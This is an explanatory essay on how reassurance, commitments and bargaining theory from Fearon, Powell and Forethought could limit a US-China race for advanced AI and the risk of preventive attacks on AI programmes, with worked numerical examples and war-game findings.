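# How commitments and reassurance between states could limit an AI arms race

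## Why a state might act alone against a rival's AI programme

Reassurance means words or acts that a state uses to convince a rival that it does not intend to exploit or attack it. A commitment is a promise about future conduct. Governments have long used both to keep crises and arms races from ending in war, and scholars now ask whether they could also work between states developing advanced AI. They worry that a government that fears a rival's lasting dominance may attack, sabotage or race before the rival achieves it, even where both governments would do better with a deal.

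Suppose that the United States is about a year away from AI systems that outperform people at nearly every intellectual task, and that China is well behind. Officials in Beijing can wait and hope that the American lead matters less than they fear. They can race by moving money, chips and engineers into their own programme and spending less time on safety tests. They can sabotage the American work, for instance by corrupting a training run (the long computation that produces a model) or striking data centres. Or they can bargain now for promises about how Washington will later use its systems. In this example the United States is the leader and China the laggard, terms that refer only to AI capability. The problem would be much the same if the roles were reversed.

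Unilateral actions are steps that a state takes without its rival's agreement, either to avoid falling behind or to win outright. They include racing, sabotage, open attack and secret development. In a preventive attack, a state strikes now because it expects to be weaker later, whether or not it expects its rival to attack.

A state may fear that waiting would let a rival gain what analysts call a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose its preferred outcomes on all its rivals and keep doing so. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) list some ways AI might confer this advantage, including new weapons, devastating cyberattacks and an end to nuclear deterrence. They call these capabilities speculative and doubt that anyone can yet say whether such an advantage is possible.

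Forecasts differ widely on how a state that is behind in AI would respond. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to disable any rival AI project that threatens their survival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also expect sabotage and even military strikes if states race. Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets on the other's soil without using nuclear weapons. He judged in February 2026 that neither government was yet thinking in terms of sudden defeat, but that a single clear threshold on the way to superintelligence could change this. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that a state able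 to destroy some of an attacker's cities stays dangerous to invade, whatever AI the attacker has.

Nuclear weapons make an attack on a rival's data centres extremely risky, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival gaining a decisive advantage. It notes that the United States ran that risk in the Cuban missile crisis. In the same volume as Fearon's chapter, Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research institute, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is close to a disarming breakthrough has the same motive to strike as if it were right.

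### Promising not to misuse AI and promising not to build it

People often confuse two kinds of promise in this debate. Restraint is a promise not to use AI-based power to threaten another state's survival. In a restriction agreement, states promise to limit, slow or halt some kinds of AI development.

A state can promise restraint in how it uses AI while building it as fast as it can. In Patell and Guest's version, the United States might acquire systems that would let it easily overwhelm its adversaries, but would promise not to do so. Patell and Guest deliberately leave out proposals to forgo superintelligence. Conversely, a restriction agreement may cap the size of training runs but include no promise about how either side will use the models it already has.

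The promises also fail in different ways. The leader has to honour a promise of restraint only once it has the power concerned, which is when other states are least able to punish a breach. A restriction agreement takes effect immediately and covers things that already exist, such as chips and data centres, but each party may hope to gain by cheating while the other complies. Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence raise this objection, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that under some conditions a moratorium would serve a state's own interest.

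Patell and Guest argue that restraint is meant to spare the United States a very damaging war, and that the country would give up only the option of overwhelming others. This is their reply to readers who see restraint as a concession to an adversary. As a precedent, they cite the Cold War, when the United States at times shaped its nuclear forces for stability and accepted being less able to win a nuclear war.

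### Why a deal should be possible

Most current thinking about these choices starts from the bargaining model of war. Scholars now most often use the version in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon asks why rational governments ever fight, given that war destroys things both sides value. Both would be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement the war would eventually produce.

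In a simple example, states A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side 0.1. On average, war is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. B will accept any split that leaves it more than 0.3, and so gives A less than 0.7. Both states therefore do better than war under any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. These splits make up the bargaining range. In general, the range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>, where p is A's chance of winning and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are the costs of war to A and B. Its width is the sum of these costs, here 0.2.

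In the AI case, the two countries would be competing over who has access to the best models once the technology matures, how they divide the economic gains, and what each may do with AI in its armed forces. Instead of going to war, a state would use sabotage or an air campaign against its rival's AI programme.

In the model, Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of what is at stake, so a government that thinks its survival depends on the outcome will count even a terrible war as a fairly small cost. If each side's cost, c, falls from 0.1 to 0.02, the range of deals that both prefer to war shrinks from 0.2 to 0.04. Fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage can shrink the range in this way even if the weapons stay the same.

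The result rests on three assumptions. There must be some true probability of victory, even if nobody knows it. Leaders must not enjoy gambling for its own sake. And the states must be able to divide the prize finely enough for some settlement to fall within the range. The last assumption looks doubtful for AI because only one state can be dominant, but Fearon gives little weight to indivisibility as a cause of war, since states can usually add side payments or link one issue to another. Much of what AI could bring is also easy to share. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, argues that a laggard would far rather have a guaranteed share of the economic abundance than risk nuclear war, but guaranteeing that share is the difficult part.

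### Why deals fail all the same

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states fail to reach a bargain that both would prefer. One is that states have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. The other is the commitment problem, in which a deal both sides would like fails because one of them will later have reason to break it.

Private information can hide the bargaining range. Suppose the costs are still 0.1 each, but A has secret reasons to put its own chance of winning at 0.75, and B has secret reasons to put its own chance at 0.55. A then insists on at least 0.65, while B insists on at least 0.45, which leaves at most 0.55 for A. No division satisfies both, even though a bargaining range exists around the true probability.

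The two governments often cannot simply tell each other what they know, because each gains by looking stronger or more determined than it is, and each knows this about the other. Fearon shows that in his model, a statement B can make without giving up or risking anything has no effect, because B would always say whatever makes A demand least, so A learns nothing from it. His historical example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's odds at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, and Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. Yet Japan could not convince Russian leaders that they were overconfident, because a weak Japan would have made the same boasts.

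This kind of error is easy to make with AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* notes that outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images, but find it much harder to learn which algorithms it runs or what the newest unreleased model can do. Laboratories have a motive to hide their strength as well as to exaggerate it, because proving how far ahead they are also shows a rival what to steal or destroy.

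A commitment problem can prevent a deal even when neither side has any secrets. Suppose that striking first gives a large advantage, so that A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks and 0.45 if B does. If each side also loses 0.1 of the value at stake by fighting, A must have at least 0.65 in peacetime not to attack, and B will let A have at most 0.55. These demands are as incompatible as those in the example of private information, but now neither government is mistaken. Both would accept a 60–40 split if some authority could enforce it, but no such authority stands above states, so neither can trust the other to keep to it. Fearon thinks that first-strike advantages seldom cause a war by themselves and more often make other disputes harder to settle, by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept.

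Commitment problems can also arise when power shifts, because the rising state may gain the means and the motive to demand new terms later. They can also arise when states bargain over a source of strength, such as strategic territory or advanced chips, because a state that makes a concession now will be weaker in the next negotiation.

In the extreme case, one state would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could impose its will on all the others. States ordinarily keep promises partly because they would lose trade, allies and reputation by breaking them. A state with a decisive advantage would not face those losses, and its rivals know this in advance. A state that is behind may therefore fully believe the current leaders of the state ahead and still see nothing that would make their successors keep the agreement.

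Remedies have to match the cause. Inspections, shared evaluations of models and other forms of transparency help with private information. So do costly signals, which are acts that reveal a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would lose too much by taking them. Penalties, benefits that stop if the stronger side breaks the deal, and steps that put certain actions out of its reach help with a commitment problem, because they change what that side will want, or be able, to do later. They can make its commitment credible, meaning that the other side believes it because the stronger side will either have an interest in keeping it or be unable to break it. Fearon adds that a rising state may gain by limiting or giving away some of its new strength, if doing so prevents an attack.

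Some measures, such as public pledges, provide both information and commitment. Patell and Guest observe that a pledge tells others about a government's intentions and also puts its reputation at risk if it breaks its word. But information and commitment are not interchangeable. Opening a laboratory to inspectors does little to reassure a state that is behind and already knows how strong the leader will be, and it could turn a vague anxiety into a firm reason to act.

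### When trust can help

Arms races often grow out of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer leave another less safe. The dilemma is most severe when states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI makes them hard to tell apart, because a model that finds flaws in a country's own software for engineers to repair can find the same flaws in a rival's. Each government may therefore see the other's programme as a threat, even if both want only safety.

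Whether trust can stop such a race depends on what each state wants most. Two simple games from game theory illustrate the possibilities. In both, states A and B each choose either to hold back on dangerous AI development or to race. Each cell gives A's result and then B's, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state would most like to race while the other holds back:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
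|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If state B holds back, state A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore races whatever it believes about B, and B reasons in the same way, so each gets 2 when both could have had 3. Even if A were certain that B would hold back, it would race to get 4 instead of 3, so preventing the race requires changing the payoffs rather than building trust.

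The assurance game, or stag hunt, takes its other name from hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Here each state likes mutual caution best:

| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A does best by copying B. It wants to hold back if B will, and it races only out of fear that B is racing. If the payoffs are treated as quantities, A should hold back whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Anything that raises this estimate, such as a believable signal or a working inspection, can lead both states to hold back instead of racing, without changing what either wants.

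Fearon remarks in passing that two states in a stag hunt should be able to coordinate on restraint by talking, but this assumes that each knows which game the other is playing. A government with prisoner's dilemma preferences also wants its rival to hold back, so it too will claim to favour mutual caution. The rival therefore cannot tell from words alone which kind of government it faces.

The AI race could be either game. In the model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), which one it is depends on whether the expected gain from racing ahead outweighs the shared danger of hurried development. Repetition may do little to sustain cooperation here. It often helps in a prisoner's dilemma because each player can punish cheating in the next round. But in Fearon's example of two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other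 in the back, the victim gets no next round, and a state might not get one either if its rival gained a decisive strategic advantage.

### Companies build the systems, and rivals may still see the state

The discussion so far has focused on governments, but private companies build most of the world's frontier AI. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide what their companies do. Patell and Guest defend the focus on governments at more length. The US military can buy AI from private companies, and in 2025 the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Governments and AI companies may also develop closer ties as the systems become more powerful.

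Even if a state has not drawn on its private companies' AI abilities, rivals may assume that it has. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly connected the company's abilities with American state power. A pledge from Washington that covered only federal agencies would not ease that suspicion.

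## Checking whether the rival has reason to strike or race

Before a government designs an offer, it needs to know what its rival would gain by attacking or racing. An offer achieves little if the rival never had reason to attack, and it fails if the rival would still gain more by attacking than by accepting. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell worked out when a shift in power makes every believable offer too small to prevent an attack, even if the states have no secrets from each other.

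### Why a fast-rising state may be unable to offer enough

Suppose that states A and B share a prize that yields 1 a year, and that each values next year's yield at 90% of this year's (a discount factor of 0.9). The whole stream is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the states fight, the winner keeps the whole stream and each side loses a one-off amount, c. A has a 0.5 chance of winning if it fights today but only a 0.1 chance from next year on, because B is about to become much stronger. For example, B might be close to finishing an AI system that will transform its armed forces.

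Let c be 1. Powell's argument then runs as follows:

1. If A attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. B must offer at least this much to prevent the attack.
2. This year B can give A at most the whole yield, which is 1.
3. Next year B could expect 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 from a war, so it will not settle for less. That leaves at most 2 for A out of the 10 still to come.
4. A values those 2 at 1.8 today, so B's best believable offer is worth 2.8. A attacks, because 2.8 is less than 4.

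Both states would prefer to split the prize equally forever, which would give each 5 instead of 4. But A knows B will want new terms next year and will be strong enough to get them.

In general, let V be the value of the whole stream, W<sub>A</sub> and W<sub>B</sub> what each state can expect from a war now, W′<sub>B</sub> what B can expect from a war next year, and δ the discount factor. Bargaining fails when

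δW′<sub>B</sub> − W<sub>B</sub> > V − (W<sub>A</sub> + W<sub>B</sub>).

The left side is how much B's power grows in one period, and the right side is what the states save by not fighting. In the example, B's power grows by 7.2 − 4 = 3.2, while the states save only 2.

A's incentive to attack also depends on what it expects B to offer once B is stronger. The figure of 2.8 assumes that B will give up everything it would rather lose than fight for. Under that assumption, waiting is worth 1.9 + 0.9c to A and fighting now is worth 5 − c, so A does better by attacking only when c is below about 1.63. B might instead offer only just enough to keep A from fighting. A war next year would be worth 0.1 × 10 − c = 1 − c to A, which is zero or less once c reaches 1. Waiting is then worth at most 1 + max(0, 0.9 − 0.9c), so A does better by attacking whenever c is below 4.

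Reassurance can help most when each side's loss from war falls between these two figures. If each side would lose 3, B would rather give A a fair share next year than fight over it, and A will wait if it believes B will offer one. If each would lose only 1, no promise about future shares is enough, and B would have to slow its own rise or make itself unable to use some of its new power.

Powell uses d for the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys. He finds that when states care about the future almost as much as the present, war follows if one side's chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d). If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a fall of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If war destroys half of the prize or more, no shift is large enough to cause war.

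The same condition covers disputes over things that are themselves a source of power, such as strategic territory. Powell builds on Fearon's earlier model, in which states never fight over such things as long as each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly. War becomes a risk when one more concession changes the balance sharply, as when a state gains a mountain pass that opens up its neighbour's defences. This supports Mazarr's worry, from the previous section, about a single clear threshold on the way to superintelligence.

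### What changes the answer

Nuclear weapons raise the expected loss from attacking. Suppose A's loss from attacking, c, would be 1 in a conventional war, but A sees a 10% chance of nuclear retaliation that would add a loss of 40. Its expected loss rises to 5, and it does better to wait even if B will later take everything. But the threat deters A less if its leaders think their country's survival is at stake. If they value the prize at 2 a year instead of 1, A does better to attack whenever its expected loss is below 8, so an expected loss of 5 no longer deters it.

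A slower shift can remove A's motive to attack. Suppose that A's chance of winning still falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but by 5 percentage points a year over eight years. With c at 1, attacking now is worth 4. If A takes the whole yield this year and next year gets only what it could then win by fighting, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × (4.5 − 1) = 4.15. Waiting is also better in each later year, whatever the war costs, because B can always compensate A for each year's small loss out of that year's yield.

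A may also doubt that the shift will happen. Suppose c, the loss from war, is 3, so that A would attack if it were sure of the shift. If A thinks the balance may stay even, it gains from attacking only when it puts the chance of the shift above about 44%. When c is only 1, that threshold falls to about 17%. So doubt holds A back mainly when the losses from war are already large, and a government that relies on its rival's scepticism about AI is taking a risk if the rival also thinks it could attack with little loss.

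The example assumes that a war settles the matter permanently, but a strike on data centres might only delay B's rise. Suppose the delay is three years and A would otherwise get nothing from next year on. Even if A keeps the entire prize during the delay, it gains only 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.44, so it must lose less than that for the strike to be worthwhile. A would probably lose more in a full-scale war, but it might lose less in a cyberattack that B could not trace.

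If A would lose too much by attacking, it may still have reason to race. Suppose A can keep the balance even by spending s a year on its own AI programme, and the two states then split the prize equally. A gets 5 − 10s, compared with 1 if it does nothing, so it will spend up to 0.4 a year, four-fifths of its share. Nuclear deterrence does not reduce this motive. In the model, racing costs A only money, but Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote a chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that companies and countries in a hurry also cut corners on safety and security.

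An endless arms race can itself become a reason for war. If s is 0.35 and c is 3, racing is worth 1.5 to A and attacking is worth 2. Powell describes President Eisenhower making a similar calculation in 1953 as he considered the future Soviet nuclear force. Eisenhower seems to have believed that the United States could deter an attack, but he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ready indefinitely might drive the country to war or some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, the United States would have to consider starting a war at the best moment it could choose.

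### A checklist for judging the rival's incentives

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash applied this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. They set out the variables that push a state towards preventive war and worked through three scenarios in which one might start. They studied the politics and took no position on whether or when AGI would arrive. RAND published a later version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

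Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes their four variables in his newsletter (Clark, *Import AI 430*, 2025). They are the kind of power shift a state expects, how well different preventive actions would work, what those actions would cost, and whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable. The table lists them as questions and adds two that follow from Powell's models.

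| Question about the rival | Answers that make an attack more likely | Answers that make it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| What shift in power does it expect? | A large, sudden and lasting one | A gradual one, or one it can reverse by catching up |
| Would an attack work? | The whole programme depends on a few sites | The programme has many protected sites that can replace one another |
| What would an attack cost? | It expects to stay hidden or to keep the fighting limited | It expects nuclear retaliation |
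| Does it think conflict is inevitable? | It expects invasion or extreme demands once the other side is stronger | It expects terms it can live with |
| Can it afford to keep racing? | The cost has no end in sight | It can keep up cheaply, or can do without parity |
| What do its leaders stand to gain at home? | A successful attack would help them stay in power | An attack would put their position at risk |

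The last question matters because a deal that benefits a country can still hurt the people who run it. In Powell's model of domestic politics, the faction in power may choose a war that leaves less to share, because it expects victory to keep it in office.

Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. According to passages that Clark quotes, it is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. Burdette and Demelash say that leaders might risk using force if they also see the enemy as committed to destroying them and believe they can avoid setting off a general war. Leaders would have to hold several extreme beliefs at once, which helps to explain why the two think war unlikely. In Clark's reading, the risk falls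 if AI spreads slowly through the economy and armed forces, because lagging states would feel they had time to catch up.

They also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Most of the worry about reassurance is that a laggard will strike the leader, but here the leader strikes a laggard that is catching up. The worked example suggests one reason. Suppose A's chance of winning falls by the same 40 points, but from 0.9 to 0.5. If the rising state will concede only what it must, A does better by attacking now at any cost below 8, compared with 4 in the original case, because a state that is nearly sure to win has more to gain by fighting early. The leader might therefore also need assurances about what the laggard will do once it has caught up.

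Several of these questions are about what the rival's leaders believe. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, tries to answer them for China. It argues that Beijing will follow American progress closely and that American projects probably cannot keep their technical work secret from Chinese intelligence, so Chinese fears should roughly match the real danger. But it also says that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. That doubt reduces the pressure to act now. If it disappeared quickly, though, Chinese leaders could expect a sudden shift with little time to bargain over it.

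Public talk of strikes can also convince a rival that conflict is coming. In 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, about how each country might gain or lose power as AGI develops. An editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, *Military strikes on China's data centers?* (2026), attacked *Superpowers and AGI* for discussing strikes on Chinese data centres as an extreme way to stop China developing AGI first. The editorial acknowledged that the lead author, Jacob Stokes, had warned of escalation, but it stressed the think tank's ties to the US government and suggested that such ideas could become official policy. An editorial is weak evidence of what China's leaders think, but it shows how Chinese readers may learn of American debates.

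States can change some of the answers. Burdette and Demelash suggest spreading out, hardening and duplicating data centres so that an attack would achieve less. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, and would put avoiding a strategic disaster ahead of winning the race. Mueller compares this with the Cold War in *AGI Rideout*, a RAND podcast from September 2026. Many people feared a surprise attack in the 1950s, but by the late 1960s both superpowers had arsenals that could survive one, and crises became less intense because neither side had to act at once.

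### Why experts disagree about the danger

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who expect states to disable threatening AI projects, are at the other extreme from Burdette and Demelash. In a game-theory model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each ends up sabotaging the other. Adding AI "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. But the model starts from a prisoner's dilemma, so mutual sabotage follows largely from the payoffs that the author assumed.

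In his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon disputes that AI would shift military power enough to justify an attack. He considers how AI might free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. It might break into the rival's nuclear command system, but the rival can cut that system off from outside networks. It might make missile defence nearly perfect, but the rival could then smuggle small nuclear weapons into the attacker's cities in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. A first strike to destroy the rival's whole arsenal would need an enormous number of things to go right at once, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. AI might predict success, but leaders could not tell whether to trust the prediction without real cases to test it against.

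Fearon admits that he has no answer if AI can do anything that physics allows, such as brainwashing the officers who control the weapons. But he says that anyone who assumes this can imagine endless threats with no defence, and that the only rational policy would then be to destroy all advanced AI work everywhere at once. He prefers to ask what even a superintelligence could not do, such as predict an attack plan that a general picks by tossing a coin in private. He expects more harm from terrorists with biological or chemical weapons, and from propaganda that destroys trust within societies, than from a war between great powers.

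This is a strong argument against invading a nuclear-armed state, or against expecting such a state to give up its vital interests. It is less convincing about sabotage, because a government that corrupts a rival's training run may not expect a nuclear response. Leaders could also reject Fearon's reasoning. Brundage and Mueller both warn that leaders could strike because they believe a rival is about to neutralise their nuclear deterrent. Fearon accepts that short timelines could make leaders panic, and that states might start a costly and dangerous arms race to make sure they could still retaliate.

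In the same volume, the political scientist Sarah Kreps says uncertainty about AI is more dangerous than AI's power. She worries about a long period in which states know that AGI may be coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what those rivals intend. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She therefore thinks a faster race could be safer, provided governments and leading companies can follow one another's progress through published test results, the scale of training runs and similar signs. Once AGI exists, she adds, it could simulate crises and warn leaders how a rival is likely to read their actions.

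Kreps deals well with wars that begin with a misjudgement, but much less well with the commitment problem. A fast and visible race would leave the rising state less time to compensate its rival, and would remove the doubt that might otherwise hold the rival back. Powell gives an example in which better information made war more likely. Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted, and became ready to fight as it grew confident that he wanted more than it would ever give.

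Uncertainty can therefore encourage or discourage risky action. A RAND paper that an Argentine defence university reposted as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* reaches the same view from the history of power shifts and nuclear proliferation. It argues that uncertainty about AGI's effects could make the pressure to attack especially strong, but could also deter leaders from taking great risks while the danger remains unclear.

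Kreps's case also depends on states being open with one another. She concedes that openness is itself a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that does not. She also concedes that China might see an advantage in secrecy. Writing in 2025, she put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to being right, the ambiguous period that worries Kreps will be short, but states will also have little time to agree on anything before power shifts.

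On balance, there is little reason to expect open war between nuclear powers, because leaders would need to believe both that they faced ruin and that they could escape retaliation. Covert sabotage looks more likely, since the attacker has less to lose and a delay of a year or two may justify it. Leaders could decide to race without holding any such extreme beliefs.

### What players do in simulated crises

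No state has yet faced this choice, so researchers have turned to war games. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, 2026) introduces one called Breakwater. RAND uses it to study when competitors in the AI race might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, how their beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. In April 2026 RAND described the results as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. They may suggest what to study next, but they cannot yet show how likely an attack is.

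The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* summarises an earlier set of RAND exercises, which produced more definite results. In six sessions in 2025, RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials played the cabinet-level committee that advises the US president in emergencies. In the scenario, they learned that China had built an AI system that repaired software flaws very quickly, and that American spies were losing access to Chinese networks as a result. Cyberattacks then hit American factories, banks and telephone networks, and the evidence pointed to Beijing but did not prove it was responsible.

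Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before it disappeared, and several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power, and some thought this justified risking retaliation. Yet they had little reliable information about what the Chinese system could do or how American models compared with it. Powell's model predicts this behavior when a state sees its position about to worsen, but the players favored sabotage without knowing whether the shift was real.

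The exercise has limits as a forecast because all the players took the American side, none faced real consequences, and the designers had written a scenario in which access was vanishing and attacks had already begun. It is better evidence of how officials might reason in such a crisis than of how often one would occur. In another RAND exercise, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, participants debated how it would harm American security if China reached AGI before a US company did. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether being first would bring a lasting advantage.

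## Deciding when to make an offer

Two states can insure each other against losing an AI race only while neither knows which of them will lose. At that stage both fear losing, and the laggard can still hurt the leader if the leader breaks its word. Later, the leader may no longer want the insurance, and the laggard may have no way to punish a breach. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares such a deal to home insurance against lightning, which the owner has to buy before lightning strikes.

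### What an early deal is worth

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives an example in which it is certain that either the United States or China will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The winner ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. Both states value resources logarithmically, so each values going from 10 units to 100 as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

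Let p be the chance that the United States wins. Without a deal, its expected value is p × log<sub>10</sub>(10,000) + (1 − p) × log<sub>10</sub>(1) = 4p, and China's is 4(1 − p). The United States would therefore swap the gamble for any guaranteed amount above 10<sup>4p</sup> units, and China would do so for any amount above 10<sup>4(1 − p)</sup>. At even odds, the gamble is worth 100 units to each, while an even split would give each 5,000.

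| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the laggard would accept | Units left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The United States prefers an even split as long as 4p is no more than log<sub>10</sub>(5,000), or about 3.7, which means its chance of winning, p, is at most 92.5%. The same limit applies to China's chance of winning, so an even split suits both states when the American chance is between about 8% and 92%. At 99%, some deal would still be better for both than the gamble, but China could get at most about 9% of the resources.

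Forethought argues that both states should want a deal as soon as possible, even if one is already well ahead. Suppose America's chance of winning the race is 80% today and may be 70% or 90% next year. If today's estimate is fair, those two outcomes must be equally likely. The amount left to bargain over would then be 9,353 or 6,016, and the average of 7,685 is less than the 8,409 available now. This is because a move towards even odds adds less to the amount than an equal move away from them removes.

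The leader may still want to wait. Suppose the states always divide the amount left over equally. A deal today gives the United States 5,789 units and China 4,211. If the United States waits, it would get either 5,308 or 6,989, a gamble it values as much as a guaranteed 6,091. China values waiting at only 3,759. So China could offer the United States 6,150 today, and both would be better off than if they waited.

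These figures also suggest that delay is harmful mainly because a deal might never follow. If the states were sure to agree next year, they would still have all 10,000 units to divide. Waiting would only add uncertainty about the terms, which is equivalent to losing about 150 units here.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The most important assumption about preferences is that governments dislike risk this much. If they valued every unit equally, the gamble at even odds would be worth about 5,000 to each, the same as an even split, and a deal would save them only the cost and danger of the race. If they valued resources by their square root, a milder dislike of risk, an even split would suit both only when each side's chance of winning was between about 30% and 70%. If each government cared only about being ahead of the other, no division could please both, because one side's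 gain would be the other's loss.

How badly the loser does also matters. If the loser kept 100 units instead of 1, an even split would suit both sides only if each had between about a 15% and an 85% chance of winning. Governments that expect to survive defeat in reasonable shape have less reason to insure against it.

Forethought assumes that the two states agree on the odds, but a deal is still possible if both are quite overconfident. If each thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, each needs 3,981 units, and an even split still satisfies both. If each puts its own chance at 95%, each demands 6,310 units, and together they demand more than the total available. In the logarithmic example, disagreement prevents an even split only when at least one side is almost sure of victory.

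The states may also doubt that anyone will dominate. Suppose both see a 50% chance that neither will, in which case each ends up with 5,000 units. If the two are otherwise equally likely to dominate, having no deal is worth about 707 units to each instead of 100. An even split is still better, and sceptics lose little by promising to share a victory they do not expect. But they will accept fewer burdens, such as inspections, to get the deal.

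### Keeping the deal once one side is winning

Signing a deal does not change what the leader can gain by breaking it later. Suppose the states have agreed to split 10,000 units evenly, and the leader then considers seizing everything. It gets all 10,000 if it succeeds and is left with 1 if it fails. If the leader values units logarithmically, it does better by keeping the deal unless it is more than 92.5% sure of success. This limit is the same as before because the leader still chooses between 5,000 units and the same gamble.

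The laggard therefore has to keep about an 8% chance of making a breach end in disaster for the leader. With square-root values, it would need about a 30% chance. Signing early helps only if the states use the time to build arrangements that keep the leader's chance of a successful breach below the limit.

Forethought suggests that two states could grow in step, each ready to retaliate if the other grows too fast. This would require that each can observe the other's strength, that no single breach could be decisive, and that both care enough about future cooperation. Forethought also points to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles so that each superpower stayed vulnerable to the other. States could similarly leave each other some means of disabling their AI systems. Forethought also considers AI systems built to enforce a deal and a jointly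 built enforcement body. It is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not.

The weakest condition is that no single breach can be decisive. Forethought concedes that a state might secretly amass the technology it needs to break away. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, describes a similar problem in civil wars, where a faction that gains control of the state can destroy or permanently weaken its opponents with one breach of a power-sharing deal. A laggard that accepts an early promise without keeping an independent means of retaliation would be as vulnerable as those opponents.

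### Why talks over a lasting deal can stall

At even odds, both states in Forethought's example prefer any split between 1% and 99% to the gamble. That makes a deal attractive, but it also leaves them a wide range of splits to argue over. Fearon studied how such arguments delay cooperation. In his model, two states first bargain over which of two agreements to adopt, and each holds out, hoping the other will give way. Once one does, they enter a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which either can cheat.

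Concern for the future makes a deal easier to enforce, but Fearon found that it also makes states bargain harder. A state that expects to live with the terms for decades has more to gain by holding out for better ones.

In one of his examples, each side loses five times the yearly difference between its better and worse terms for every year without a deal. If both discount the future by 10% a year, they reach agreement after one year on average in the slowest version of the bargaining. If they discount it by only 2%, the average is five years. If the two possible agreements differ by only a fifth as much, the average delay at a 10% discount rate falls to about ten weeks. A government in a hurry might therefore do better to propose something close to an obvious compromise than to open with an extreme demand.

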